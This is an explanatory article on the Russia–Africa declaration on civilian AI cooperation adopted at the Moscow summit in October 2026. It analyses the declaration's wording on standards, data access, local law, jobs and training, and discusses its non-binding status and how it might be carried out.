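# The Russia–Africa declaration on artificial intelligence of October 2026

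## What did Russia and African states agree in Moscow in October 2026?

On 29 October 2026, Russia and the African states at the third Russia–Africa summit in Moscow adopted a declaration on artificial intelligence (AI). The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, in *Россия и Африка в декларации поддержали недискриминационные подходы к ИИ* (2026), gave its full title as the declaration on cooperation in the civilian application of artificial intelligence technologies. The Kremlin had published the text on its website by that evening, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия и Африка поддержали недискриминационные подходы к стандартам ИИ* (2026). The governments support technical standards that do not exclude products because of their country of origin, and they argue that every state should have equal access to the data, computing capacity and other resources that AI requires. The text is a political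 declaration, which states joint intentions but creates no duties under treaty law.

An AI model is the trained core of a system such as a chatbot. It is a very large set of numbers that developers adjust, using text, images or other data, until the system gives useful answers. Computing capacity means the specialised chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. Training a large model takes far more computing capacity than answering one user's question, so a country may be able to run models that it could not have trained.

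The digital divide is the gap between countries, or between people, in access to networks, computing and digital skills. Sovereign AI is a state's ability to build, run or control AI systems without depending on a foreign government or company. A government that trains its own model on its own machines has a lot of this ability, one that downloads a foreign model and runs it in its own country has some, and one that pays for a foreign company's online service has very little, because the company can change the service or cut it off.

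Most of the early detail about the AI declaration came from Russian state media, including RIA Novosti, which says it was an information partner of the summit. Its quotations from the declaration link to the Kremlin's copy, so anyone who reads Russian can check them. Its headlines need more caution, as do the attendance and trade figures, which come from the Russian government even when other outlets report them.

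### The Russia–Africa summits

The summits bring Russia's president together with the leaders of African states. The first took place in Sochi in October 2019, the second in St Petersburg in July 2023, and the third in Moscow on 28 and 29 October 2026, alongside an economic and humanitarian forum.

In principle, the meetings are for the whole continent. The *Erklärung des zweiten Russland-Afrika-Gipfels* (2023), an unofficial German translation of the St Petersburg declaration, lists the participants as the heads of state and government of Russia and of the African states that the United Nations recognises, with representatives of the African Union (the continent's main intergovernmental body) and of the leading regional blocs. The UN has 54 African members, and the state agency TASS reported from Sochi in 2019 that Russian President Vladimir Putin had welcomed the heads of 54 delegations.

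Between summits, officials keep in touch through a standing framework, the Russia–Africa Partnership Forum. Russian and African foreign ministers met under it in Cairo in December 2025. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said the conference had laid "solid groundwork" for the next summit, according to *Russia lays groundwork for next Africa summit* in Tanzania's The Citizen. Putin announced the start of preparations a few weeks later, according to Interfax's *Third Russia-Africa summit to take place this year* (2026).

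Kremlin officials described the purpose of the Moscow summit differently. Yury Ushakov, a Kremlin aide, told journalists before the summit that the main idea was to expand cooperation in every field and help strengthen the sovereignty of African states. The motto, "For peace, security and development", was the same as at the earlier summits, as RIA Novosti reported in *Ушаков рассказал о целях саммита "Россия — Африка"* (2026). Putin's press secretary, Dmitry Peskov, had given a narrower description in April. Commenting on worsening security in Mali, he said the summit was a platform mainly for trade, investment and cultural ties, and "perhaps to a lesser extent" for security, according to Interfax's *Peskov* (2026).

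*Russia woos African leaders at Moscow summit* (2026), an AFP report by Maria Panina published by eNCA, focused more on geopolitics. Russia is under heavy Western sanctions over its war in Ukraine, provides security assistance to several African governments, and has long looked to the continent as a counterweight to Western influence. Ushakov was fairly open about this, calling the two sides "natural allies in building a multipolar world order", one in which power no longer sits mainly with the West.

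African leaders have their own reasons to attend. In *Remarks by President Cyril Ramaphosa during a Plenary Session*, South Africa's president told the 2023 summit that the two sides had pledged at Sochi to cooperate in a "mutually beneficial" way. The AI declaration uses the same phrase about access to AI resources. For the 2026 summit, the news reports in allAfrica's *African Leaders Gather* (2026) give more concrete aims. Kenya's president, William Ruto, wanted export markets and investment, and Rwanda hoped for progress on trade, aviation, education and nuclear technology. AI was expected to be on the summit's agenda, but the reports do not list it among either country's aims.

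Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman of the Russian foreign ministry, said that trade between Russia and African countries exceeded $27 billion in 2025, according to the same allAfrica page. That is an average of about $500 million for each of 54 countries. The figure covers all trade, so it doesn't show how much technology Russia sells in Africa, let alone how much AI. Growth has been a theme since the beginning. In Sochi, Putin considered it possible to double trade in four to five years, TASS reported.

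### The documents

On 26 October, three days before the AI declaration appeared, Ushakov told journalists that the summit would adopt three important documents once its two plenary sessions were over. Anton Balakirev, of the state broadcaster's news site Vesti, listed them in *Ушаков анонсировал принятие важных документов после саммита "РФ-Африка"* (2026):

- a final declaration, here the Moscow Declaration, to record agreed approaches to Russian–African cooperation and to joint work in international affairs
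- a declaration on cooperation in artificial intelligence
- an action plan for the Russia–Africa Partnership Forum for 2027–2029 (the Action Plan 2027–2029), which follows a plan for 2023–2026

Ushakov described the AI text as a "second, separate declaration". The headline and opening line of the report that quotes him, RIA Novosti's *Ушаков рассказал о соглашении по ИИ по итогам саммита "Россия — Африка"* (2026), instead use the word "agreement" for a text that the parties would sign. Governments often use that stronger word for treaties. "Declaration" is accurate and matches the title of the published text.

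The Moscow Declaration is by far the broader of the two. *3rd Russia-Africa Summit adopts declaration calling for multipolar world order, expanded cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarises it, citing the Kremlin. The governments call for more African representation on the UN Security Council and oppose "unilateral coercive measures", Russia's usual term for sanctions. They want lower trade barriers, more investment in African industry, and cooperation on nuclear power, gas, fertiliser and the processing of critical minerals. They also propose a permanent high-level dialogue on counterterrorism, food security and information security. The declaration also addresses the lasting effects of colonialism and the return of cultural property.

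The Moscow Declaration also lists AI among further priorities, alongside digital technologies, science, education and healthcare. Xinhua mentions that line but not the separate AI declaration. Alyona Prokina (2026) also leaves out the AI declaration in *Россия и страны Африки приняли декларацию и план действий до 2029 года*, her account of Putin's closing statement for the Russian television station Channel Five. She gives the results of the summit as the Moscow Declaration and the Action Plan 2027–2029. It is unclear whether the omission was Putin's or Prokina's, but either way the AI declaration was not the day's main result.

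Ushakov said that Russia and various African countries would also sign intergovernmental and interagency documents, memoranda and commercial contracts, and that his office had counted 33 "documents of this kind", according to RIA Novosti's *По итогам саммита "Россия — Африка" подпишут пакет из 33 документов* (2026). His wording suggests that these 33 are agreements with particular countries, separate from the three main documents, which belong to the summit as a whole. Some reports, however, count the AI declaration among the 33.

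Unlike a declaration by dozens of governments, a commercial contract can oblige a named company to deliver something by a date. Neither RIA Novosti nor AFP listed the 33 papers or said whether any of them dealt with AI. The figure of 33 is a forecast from two days before the summit opened, not a count of what the parties signed.

### Who attended

By 20 July, more than 30 countries had confirmed that they would take part, according to a headline on the Vesti site. Just before the summit, Ushakov expected delegations from 48 African countries, 22 of them headed by national leaders. Xinhua, citing the Kremlin, gave the same figures after the event, describing the 22 leaders as heads of state. But Prokina reported that Putin, in his closing statement, said the leaders of 21 African states had taken part.

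| Source | When | Countries | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ushakov, in eNCA | before the summit | 48 | 22 |
| Putin, in Prokina | at the close | not given | 21 |
| Kremlin, in Xinhua | after the close | 48 | 22 |

Most likely, one leader dropped out and the Kremlin kept using its earlier figure. Definitions might also play a part, since Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, who flew to Moscow for the summit, is his country's head of government but not its head of state. But a count of "leaders" that includes heads of government should be higher than a count of heads of state alone, and Putin's number is the lower one.

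On either count, over half of the 48 delegations came without their country's leader, and six of Africa's 54 UN members are not among the 48. The best-documented absentee is President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, who sent his prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva. AFP reported this alongside the news that Félix Tshisekedi, president of the neighbouring Democratic Republic of Congo, would attend. The two countries are in conflict over the M23, a Rwandan-backed rebel movement that has seized large parts of eastern Congo, but AFP did not say that this was why Kagame stayed at home. Putin was due to meet Mali's military ruler, Assimi Goïta, whose government uses Russian paramilitaries against jihadist fighters.

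RIA Novosti attributes the AI declaration to "Russia and the countries of Africa" but does not list the governments, so a delegation's presence in Moscow does not show that its government endorsed the text. It is also weak evidence that the government cares about the text or plans to act on it.

### Putin's invitation to work together on AI

Putin discussed AI at the plenary session on 29 October, hours before the first reports on the declaration. He called it one of the future foundations of humanity's development and said it could not develop "without intellect and mathematical schools and without energy". He said Russia had both and was ready to develop AI with its African partners. The remarks are in RIA Novosti's *В России есть все необходимые компоненты для развития ИИ, заявил Путин* (2026).

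Life.ru, a news site partly funded by Russia's digital ministry, gives a fuller version in *Путин предложил странам Африки вместе развивать ИИ-технологии* (2026). Putin told the delegates that the subject had been discussed in some detail at an exhibition the day before. He said he was counting on Russia and African countries to use their competitive advantages and move together "in promising directions". That morning he had also said that Russia was helping African countries introduce advanced digital services, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия помогает странам Африки внедрять цифровые сервисы, заявил Путин* (2026).

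Putin's offer was very vague. In the passages that the two outlets quote, he named no product, sum of money, partner country or date, and he did not explain which African advantages he had in mind. He listed mathematicians and energy among AI's needs, but not the specialised chips that a data centre must have to train or run a large model. The governments' list in the AI declaration is longer and includes training data, computing capacity, software and hardware, all of which Putin left out.

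## What does the AI declaration say?

Between 21:13 and 22:11 on 29 October, RIA Novosti published at least eight short reports on the AI declaration, each with a single quotation. Two of the quotations overlap, so together they cover seven passages. Because these are only extracts, they can show what the governments wrote about a subject, but not that they left a subject out.

### The preamble

According to the headline of the first report, Russia and Africa had agreed to strengthen cooperation in AI. The headline was based on a weaker sentence, in which the governments are "confirming the common aspiration" to further strengthen "equal and mutually beneficial" cooperation in information and communication technologies, including AI.

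That sentence comes from the preamble, the opening part, where governments set out their motives before saying what they will do. The best evidence is that the quotation in RIA Novosti starts with "We", skips some words and continues with a participle, "confirming", while the other passages have main verbs such as "we support". The sentence also introduces the abbreviation for AI, which drafters normally do near the top. So the agreement in the headline is a wish that the governments said they already shared.

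Russia uses similar language with other regions. ASEAN's *Kazan Declaration 2026* (2026), a joint text of Russia and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, includes a pledge to "deepen cooperation" in sectors ranging from energy to tourism. It lists AI as one part of science and technology.

The preamble's Russian word for "equal", *равноправный*, means equal in rights, so it describes the standing of the partners rather than how they divide the gains. "Mutually beneficial" means that both sides expect something in return, unlike with aid. Under the preamble, a Russian company could charge an African ministry the full market price for a chatbot, and a ministry could ask for a discount in exchange for data.

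### How much each verb promises

Diplomats choose the verbs in a declaration carefully, because the verb determines how much a government has promised. Each of the seven passages has a different verb, and the table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest. Diplomats could disagree about the order in the middle, but are unlikely to disagree about which verb comes first or last.

| Wording | Subject | What the governments commit to |
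|---|---|---|
| "confirming" (*подтверждая*) | cooperation in general | nothing new |
| "we note the importance of" (*отмечаем важность*) | AI companies obeying local law | agreeing that it matters |
| "we emphasise" (*подчеркиваем*) | jobs and retraining | the same, more firmly |
| "we welcome" (*приветствуем*) | work on the digital divide | approving of such work |
| "we support" (*поддерживаем*) | standards and market access | backing a process, for example in negotiations |
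| "we uphold" (*отстаиваем*) | equal access to AI resources | arguing for a principle against others |
| "we undertake to work on" (*обязуемся вести работу*) | training | making some effort of their own |

If an African government wants Russia to teach its civil servants how to buy and check AI systems, what Russia has to do depends on the wording the two sides agree. If they "note the importance" of such courses, Russia can do nothing and still keep its word. If they "support" the courses, Russia wouldn't have to run any, but it would look inconsistent if it blocked one that somebody else was paying for. If they "undertake to work on" the courses, Russia has to do something, and a year later an African minister could fairly ask what it had done. The minister would have no number to check the answer against unless the governments had written something like "Russia will train 200 civil servants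 a year until 2029".

These verbs differ only in political weight, since even the strongest creates no treaty duty. The differences are easy to miss in news reports. RIA Novosti puts a summary written by its own AI tool above each report. In the summary on standards, the governments stress "the need" for compatible standards, but in the declaration they "support" the development of compatible approaches. In one of the two headlines on its report about local law, Russia and Africa call on developers to obey that law, but in the quotation below the headline, they note that obeying it is important.

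### Training and university exchange

The commitment on training has the strongest verb, but the rest of the sentence weakens it somewhat. As quoted by RIA Novosti, the governments undertake to work on "building up efforts" to train people and develop human capital (the skills and knowledge of a workforce) in AI. Because they promise only to work on increasing their efforts, a government could claim to have complied after a small increase in training.

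The measures that follow are more concrete. They include:

- cooperation between universities, academic exchanges and joint degree or course programmes
- further training for civil servants, researchers, teachers and specialists in priority sectors
- educational and public information materials in several languages

RIA Novosti paraphrases this list and does not quote it, so it is unclear whether the words "we undertake" apply to each item.

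The courses for civil servants could matter more than their place in the list suggests. When a government buys an AI system, officials have to write the requirements, test what the supplier delivers and decide which records the system may read. An official who can do this is harder to mislead, whichever country the supplier comes from. But people tend to buy the products they learned on. If Russian teachers use Russian models in class, the courses will also be an inexpensive way for Russian suppliers to familiarize officials with their products.

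African universities would gain courses and contacts, but the best students may not return from exchanges. The teaching materials would be in several languages, which the paraphrase does not list. These could be just English, French and Russian, which would do little for a teacher who works in Hausa or Amharic. Teaching materials are also separate from the large collections of text and speech that developers need to make a model work well in an African language.

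### Standards, interoperability and market access

The longest technical passage is about standards, which are written specifications of how to build, describe or test a product. The governments support "compatible and non-discriminatory approaches" to standards, technical requirements, evaluation methods and risk management in AI, according to RIA Novosti. They also support interoperability and "fair access to markets".

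Countries with compatible approaches can keep different rules and still accept each other's tests. If Kenya and Russia did this, a Nairobi company that had tested its credit-scoring model under Kenyan rules could sell it in Moscow without paying for a second round of tests. The choice of test also matters, because an English-only evaluation will overstate the ability of models trained mostly on English text, and a ministry that needs answers in Swahili will learn little from it.

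Standards are non-discriminatory if they do not shut out products because of their origin. Trade law has long had a similar principle, under which members of the World Trade Organization may not use technical rules to treat one member's products worse than similar products from another. For example, a ministry that wants a chatbot to answer questions about taxes can require that the system run on machines inside the country and answer 95 per cent of test questions correctly, because any supplier may try to meet those conditions. The ministry would be discriminating if it barred Russian or Chinese suppliers from bidding.

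Most real disputes over foreign technology fall in between, and these are harder to judge. For example, a ministry might require that no foreign intelligence service can legally force the supplier to hand over data. That rule names no country, but it could exclude Russian, Chinese and American companies. The quoted passage has no definition that would settle whether the rule is a reasonable security test or indirect discrimination.

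The same problem applies to risk management, which means finding out what could go wrong with a system, reducing the chance that it happens and watching for it afterwards. Some buyers consider the supplier's home country a risk, but a government that has promised a non-discriminatory approach to risk will find it a little harder to say so.

Interoperability is the ability of systems from different suppliers to work together. A hospital may have a records system from one company and an AI tool from another that summarises patients' notes. If both use a common format for records and a common way of sending requests, the hospital can replace the AI tool and keep everything else. If the tool stores its results in a format only its maker can read, the hospital has to convert years of data before it can switch, and it may keep a worse product instead, a problem economists call lock-in.

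Interoperability therefore helps buyers, and also suppliers that enter a market late. Russian AI companies are latecomers in most of Africa, as are many African start-ups. But a hospital that can easily switch from an American supplier to a Russian one can leave the Russian one just as easily, so the principle is useful to Russia only while its companies are trying to enter the market.

"Fair access to markets" is the vaguest phrase in the passage. The governments do not specify who should open which market to whom, and "fair" is looser than "equal" or "non-discriminatory", which they use elsewhere. Under Western sanctions, Russian companies have an obvious interest in African customers. The phrase could help a Russian bidder who complains about the terms of an African tender, but it would not lift any sanctions, because these mostly work through bans and licences rather than technical standards.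 If it applies equally to all parties, it also means that Russia should let African and other foreign AI products compete in its own market.

### Transparency and explainability

The governments add in brackets, in the passage on standards, that these should include "transparency and explainability" of the input and output data of AI models. RIA Novosti's sister outlet Sputnik has the same wording in its Chinese translation, so the odd phrase "input and output data" is probably not one journalist's mistake.

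Transparency means that people can find out what a system is and what data it uses. Explainability means that someone can give an understandable reason for a particular result. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a farmer a loan. The bank is transparent if it tells her that it used an AI system and that the system looked at her income, mobile payments and earlier loans. It has explained the result if it can also tell her that she was refused because her income was irregular, and that she would have got the loan with six months of steadier payments.

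How hard this is depends on the system. With a simple system of a dozen written rules, the bank can point to the one that applied. A large AI model has billions of numbers and no such rule. Developers can change one input at a time, such as the farmer's income, and see whether the answer changes, but this only approximates what happens inside the model. They can also ask a chatbot for its reasons, but the convincing paragraph it produces may have little to do with how it arrived at the answer.

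The declaration covers a model's input data and its outputs, but does not clearly mention how the model gets from one to the other. On a narrow reading, a supplier could comply by describing its data and labelling its answers as AI-generated, while keeping the model itself secret. This would suit any company with trade secrets, Russian or otherwise. On a broader reading, explaining an output means explaining why the model produced it, which is harder for the supplier. African regulators would want the broader reading because it would help them investigate a complaint like the farmer's.

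The governments support developing approaches to standards that should include explainability, but they do not demand explanations from anyone here. Before a farmer could use the standards, someone would have to write them, and a regulator or buyer would have to require them.

### Access to data and computing capacity

The governments "uphold" equal access for every state to the basic resources of AI, which include data, hardware, software and shared knowledge. RIA Novosti confusingly puts the "uphold" quotation under a headline about standards.

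The word "uphold" implies that someone else threatens the principle. Neither Russia nor any African state controls the supply of the most advanced AI chips, which American companies design and whose export the United States restricts. The passage is therefore mostly a complaint to third parties, and it suits Russia, which cannot legally buy those chips. Most African governments could buy more computing capacity if they had the money and electricity, but a right of access would not provide either.

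The principle could work against African governments when it is applied to training data. If every state should have access to such data, Russian developers can ask for African health records, satellite images or recordings of speech. The governments repeat the phrase "mutually beneficial" here, which at least gives African negotiators grounds to ask for something in exchange. The day before the declaration appeared, a Russian diplomat argued that Africa should not become a raw-material appendage of the AI economy, according to a headline on Sputnik's Chinese site. Africa would be in that position if it supplied data cheaply and bought it back as an expensive service.

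### Local law

The declaration uses one of its weakest verbs for the duties of companies. The governments note the importance of AI developers and suppliers obeying the law of the countries where people use their technologies. According to RIA Novosti, the governments give priority to the law on intellectual property, data, consumer protection and information security.

The developer that builds a model and the supplier that sells it or offers it as a service are often different companies in different countries. If a clinic in Accra uses a Russian chatbot through a South African reseller, under this principle both companies should follow Ghanaian law on patients' data, wherever the servers are. Responsibility is less clear for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines, because the developer may not know that the clinic uses it.

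In one sense, the governments are stating the obvious, since companies already have to obey the law where they do business. But enforcement is difficult in practice. A small country may lack the relevant law, or an office that could investigate a foreign AI company. If it fines one, the company can ignore the fine or leave. The principle is therefore worth most to states that already have detailed rules and a market large enough that companies don't want to lose it.

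It also favours governments over their citizens in one respect. The quoted sentence refers to national legislation without distinguishing good laws from bad. Russia punishes people for "discrediting" its army, and on a plain reading a chatbot used in Russia should respect that law too. In Russian official language, "information security" also covers harmful content as well as attacks on computers, so it is broader than "cybersecurity" in English. The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia, likewise wrote that global AI governance must operate under national regulatory frameworks.

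### The digital divide and sovereign capabilities

At 21:19, RIA Novosti quoted the governments as welcoming practical cooperation to help overcome "the digital divide, technological inequality", and ended the quotation there without an ellipsis. A longer version, published 52 minutes later, continues with "strengthening sovereign capabilities in the field of AI" and making states more self-reliant in technology. Anyone who saw only the earlier report would think the passage was purely about development.

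The two aims can conflict. If Russia gave every school in a country free access to a Russian chatbot, far more children would use AI and the digital divide would shrink, but the schools would depend on a foreign company. A small model run on machines in the capital and maintained by local engineers would do more for sovereignty, but might reach fewer children at first. Governments with little money have to choose, and the passage contains no guidance on how to do so.

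The governments list three means of cooperation: the exchange of experience, joint programmes and help with capacity-building, which usually means training people and strengthening institutions. The list begins with "including", so it could also cover data centres or chips, but it does not mention them. By "welcoming" cooperation, the governments also approve of something that is already happening or planned, though the quotation names no project.

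An African government can cite sovereignty when asking for the model itself and not just a subscription, and Russia can cite it to win customers from American companies. However, an African state that became fully self-reliant would not need Russian suppliers either.

Reducing digital inequality was already part of Russian AI diplomacy. In December 2025, the Russian foreign ministry's board confirmed the need to work with foreign partners on it, according to Interfax's *Russia for mutually profitable cooperation with foreign countries in AI sphere* (2025). This is weak evidence that Russian officials drafted this passage, because African governments have complained about the digital divide for decades and could easily have proposed the same words.

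### Work and retraining

In a sentence that RIA Novosti quotes at length, the governments emphasise that the development of AI should contribute to decent working conditions, new high-quality jobs and equal opportunities, and they ask for higher productivity. They say that whoever introduces AI should provide training and retraining, and improve digital literacy and critical thinking.

The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour, uses the term "decent work" to cover fair employment, rights at work, social protection such as sick pay and pensions, and talks between employers, workers and governments. The declaration's phrase, "decent working conditions", is similar but arguably narrower. The sentence as quoted mentions jobs and skills, but not unions or an income for people who lose their jobs.

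Productivity is output per worker or per hour, and raising it can conflict with the promise of new jobs. For example, a call centre might need 100 people to answer 5,000 calls a day. If a chatbot handled the simple questions, the centre might need only 60 people for the same number of calls, and productivity would rise by two thirds. Whether the other 40 find better work depends on whether the company grows, other employers are hiring and the retraining was any good. The governments hope for all of these good outcomes together.

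The Russian word translated as "should" (*должно*) is fairly strong and can also mean "must". But its grammatical subject is "the development of AI", so the sentence makes no person or organisation responsible. The call centre's owner, the company that sold the chatbot and the labour ministry could each say that the others were responsible. Workers would benefit only if a government turned the sentence into a rule, for instance that a company must offer retraining before it dismisses people because of AI.

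### What "civilian" leaves out

The declaration's full title limits it to the civilian application of AI, which excludes military uses such as software that picks targets, steers drones or sorts intelligence for an army. RIA Novosti's sister agency Prime omitted this limit when it described the text as a declaration on digital technologies and innovation, including AI.

Russia discusses military AI elsewhere. The Russian Federation (2026) set out its position in a paper for the UN in June. In an earlier contribution, which followed a General Assembly resolution of December 2024, it expressed interest in further discussion "at the relevant international venues". The word "civilian" therefore refers only to the subject of this declaration. It does not rule out military cooperation on AI between Russia and African governments, several of which receive Russian security assistance.

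The boundary is also hard to draw in practice. A model that finds diseased crops in satellite images can, with some adjustment, find vehicles in them. Exporters call such products dual-use. Police forces are usually civilian bodies, so face recognition for a city's police could well count as a civilian application, even when the police use it against protesters.

Russian industry's ethical principles for companies that sell AI abroad also apply only to civilian developments. The principles are set out in Alliance for AI's *Declaration on responsible export of AI technologies and software based on them*, which the alliance wrote with the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, the state body that controls sensitive exports. A Russian company that sells image-recognition software to an African agriculture ministry would presumably be covered. If the ministry then lent the software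 to the army, neither the alliance's principles nor the title of the AI declaration would settle what should happen.

### AI in the Moscow Declaration

The summit's general declaration has much less on AI. Xinhua's summary only lists AI among further priorities, although the full text may be more detailed.

Judging by the summary, the AI declaration goes into much more detail, adding positions on standards, data, jobs and the duties of companies. In the Moscow Declaration, the governments object openly to sanctions and trade barriers, while in the quoted parts of the AI declaration similar concerns appear in technical language, as non-discriminatory standards and fair access to markets. An African government that wants good relations with Washington or Brussels may find the technical wording easier to support.

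The general text goes further than the AI declaration on information security, because in it the governments propose a permanent high-level dialogue that would cover the subject. The quoted and paraphrased passages of the AI declaration mention information security only as one of the areas of law that AI companies should respect. If Russian and African officials discuss AI-made disinformation or attacks on computer networks, they may well do so in the proposed dialogue.

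## Does the declaration bind anyone, and how would it be carried out?

The AI declaration creates no legal duties. African governments cannot use it to sue Russia for failing to train their officials, and they can buy all their AI from American companies without breaching it. Carrying it out would require funding and other documents, mainly work programmes and contracts.

### Treaty or political declaration?

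A treaty is a written agreement between states that they intend international law to govern. A state that violates one breaks international law. The other parties can demand that it stop and repair the damage, and they can sue if both sides have accepted a court's jurisdiction. A treaty also continues to bind a state after its government changes. A government that ignores a political declaration risks only complaints, embarrassment and less cooperation in future.

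Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main set of rules on the subject, a document can be a treaty whatever it is called. Judges therefore have to look at its wording and circumstances. In 1978 the International Court of Justice accepted that a joint communiqué by the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey could in principle be a treaty, but found that it did not commit them to bring their dispute over the Aegean seabed before the court. In 1994 the court held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were binding, because they listed commitments that the two governments had accepted. It ruled this way even though Bahrain's minister insisted that he had never meant to conclude a treaty.

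By this test the AI declaration is almost certainly a political text, because most of the quoted verbs are as weak as "support" or "welcome". The one phrase that might suggest otherwise is "we undertake to work on" training, because the Russian verb (*обязуемся*) also appears in treaties. A lawyer for an African education ministry could try to build a case on it, but the quoted commitment has no number of students, sum of money or deadline, so a judge would have trouble deciding what Russia had to do or when it had failed to do it. Treaties also normally end with clauses on when the duties start and how a state can leave. The quoted passages include no such clauses, but journalists would probably not have quoted them even if they existed.

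Some Russian outlets nevertheless used the vocabulary of treaties. The newspaper Izvestia reported in a headline that Russia and African countries had concluded an "agreement", *Россия и страны Африки заключили соглашение о сотрудничестве в сфере ИИ* (2026), but wrote in its summary that the leaders had adopted a declaration. The business news agency Prime reported that the states had "signed" the declaration. "Declaration", the word Ushakov used before the summit, fits the text better. "Agreement" is defensible in the everyday sense, since the governments did agree on some wording, but a reader could take it to mean that Russia now has obligations to African states.

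Whether the leaders signed the text or only adopted it matters less than one might expect. In 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States, Canada and nearly all European states signed the Helsinki Final Act, and they wrote into it that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty. Even so, dissidents in Moscow set up a group to record how the Soviet government was breaking its human rights promises, and Western diplomats raised the violations at later meetings. They could do this because some of the promises were specific and the governments had arranged to meet again. African governments will also meet Russia again, but the promises on AI are much vaguer.

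A political declaration is also easier to agree on, because dozens of governments can accept one without asking their parliaments and drop it later without legal consequences. That probably suits African states that want both Russian training and American chips.

### From the declaration to a project

Suppose Zambia's health ministry wants software to check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The minister could quote a sentence from the declaration in a letter to Moscow. Officials from the two countries might then put the idea into a programme for Zambia, perhaps through a joint commission on trade. The ministry and a Russian supplier would still have to sign a contract with a price, a delivery date and a court or arbitrator for disputes. Only then could Zambia enforce anything, and its claim would normally be against the company, not the Russian state. If Russia lent Zambia the money,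 the two governments would probably need a separate binding agreement.

The Russia–Africa Partnership Forum is meant to advance such ideas between summits. Its foreign ministers met in Sochi in November 2024 and in Cairo in December 2025, and its secretariat is part of the Russian foreign ministry. This gives African officials a clear point of contact, but it also means that one of the parties coordinates everyone's work. African governments that want an independent view of progress would have to keep their own records.

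In 2026 Russia and the African Union added a second channel, political consultations to be held at least once a year. Sergey Lavrov and Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, who chairs the African Union Commission (the union's executive body), agreed to them in Addis Ababa, according to Eastleigh Voice's *AU, Russia deepen ties ahead of third Russia–Africa Summit*. They wanted a "long-term, predictable framework". The reported topics included peacekeeping, Ebola, food security, energy, infrastructure and trade, but not AI. The commission could put AI on the agenda in 2027, and it would have more weight than a single small state. But the African Union wouldn't be the buyer in a project such as a chatbot for Zambian hospitals, so the talks are better suited to agreeing common positions, for example on standards, than to carrying out projects.

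The two men also reviewed the Action Plan 2023–2026 and prepared for its successor, according to Dawan Africa's *AU Russia deepen strategic partnership ahead of Moscow summit*.

### The Action Plan 2027–2029

The new plan took at least ten months to prepare, and officials were not always clear about their progress. TASS's *Russia-Africa Forum agree plan of actions for 2026-2029* reported that Egypt's foreign minister, Badr Abdelatty, said after the Cairo conference that the participants had agreed a plan for 2026 to 2029. Daily News Egypt's *African nations, Russia convene in Cairo to draft 2026-2029 strategic action plan* reported that the ministers had met only to begin drafting it. The second account is more plausible, since the leaders approved the plan ten months later and it starts in 2027. Perhaps the ministers agreed an outline in Cairo.

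Putin told journalists after the summit that the plan contained an "extensive list of concrete tasks", including tasks for carrying out the summit's decisions, according to RIA Novosti. The AI declaration is one of those decisions, so an AI project with a date and a budget would belong in this plan. The public descriptions are much more general. Vesti quotes Putin on increasing trade and improving its structure, and Life.ru says the plan covers economic, trade, social and humanitarian work. Neither outlet mentions an AI task, a sum of money or a responsible ministry, though the plan itself may include them.

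Évariste Ndayishimiye, the president of Burundi and current chair of the African Union, gave the most demanding description of the plan. Standing beside Putin at the Kremlin, he called it the operational framework for the next three years. He said the summit's main task had been to get beyond political declarations and general commitments. He wanted priority projects with financing, timetables, responsible institutions and indicators for judging the results, according to a Senegalese press agency report on allAfrica, *Le sommet Russie-Afrique s'achève sur l'adoption d'un plan d'action triennal de coopération* (2026). He also said the participants had agreed to do this.

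These are good criteria, but the passages of the AI declaration that RIA Novosti quotes meet none of them. A training pledge that met all four might commit a named Russian university to teaching 300 Senegalese teachers by the end of 2028, with the Russian education ministry paying and both sides publishing how many finish the course.

### Contracts and memoranda

Ushakov's forecast of 33 documents was the lowest of several figures. On the last day of the summit, Anton Kobyakov, an adviser to Putin, said that more than 60 agreements had been signed at the forum, according to the business newspaper Vedomosti in *Кобяков: на форуме «Россия – Африка» подписали более 60 соглашений* (2026). Anastasia Kunitsyna (2026), in *На саммите Россия-Африка делегации подписали около 150 документов*, cites the Kremlin's website for a figure of about 150 documents. Anastasia Mikheeva (2026), in *«Россия — Африка».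 По итогам саммита и форума заключено 166 соглашений*, reports 166 agreements, using a count by the Roscongress Foundation, which organises large forums for the Russian state. The Institute for Security Studies, a South African think tank, gives its own figure in *Russia's Africa Paradox* (2026).

| Source | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ushakov, in RIA Novosti | 33 | forecast for the summit |
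| Kobyakov, in Vedomosti | more than 60 | agreements, without commercially secret ones |
| Institute for Security Studies | 146 | signed documents |
| Kremlin, in Kunitsyna | about 150 | documents between universities, news agencies, companies and others |
| Roscongress, in Mikheeva | 166 | 104 agreements and 62 memoranda |

The numbers differ mostly because people counted different things. The Kremlin's sentence about the 150 documents begins with "in addition", so at least some of them are separate from the agreements between governments that Ushakov meant. The Institute for Security Studies compares its 146 documents with 161 published agreements at the previous summit in 2023, which looks like a decline. The Roscongress figure of 166 would make it a slight increase.

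Neither comparison shows much about substance. More than a third of the documents in the Roscongress count are memoranda, in which the parties usually say they want to work together without promising to deliver anything. A single contract for a data centre would be worth more than all 62, since a university can sign a memorandum on joint AI courses and never hold one.

The key documents listed by Kunitsyna concern education, medicine, trade, transport, agriculture, public health and customs, but not AI or digital services. Some could still involve software, for instance to help customs officers decide which containers to open, and an education agreement could include AI courses. But AI would then be part of ordinary cooperation, which could have gone ahead without a separate declaration.

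### What the previous plan contained

The action plan that Russia and African governments wrote after their 2023 summit is the best guide to how they might carry out the AI declaration. They also adopted three separate declarations at that summit, on information security, terrorism and an arms race in outer space, and they presented the plan as expanding on these and on the summit's general declaration. The English text is in the Russian Embassy in South Africa's *Russia-Africa Partnership Forum Action Plan 2023–2026* (2023).

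The plan has 181 numbered points and does not mention AI. Twelve points come under the heading of information and communications technologies, and about half of those are on information security. In most of the others, the governments planned to "explore the possibilities for cooperation", share knowledge to attract investment in broadband, and hold seminars and training on subjects such as telemedicine, distance learning, e-government and satellite technology.

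More digital work is scattered through the rest of the plan:

- advice on modernising African tax information systems and customs systems
- cooperation on the digitalisation of health care
- help for technology start-ups that want to enter each other's markets
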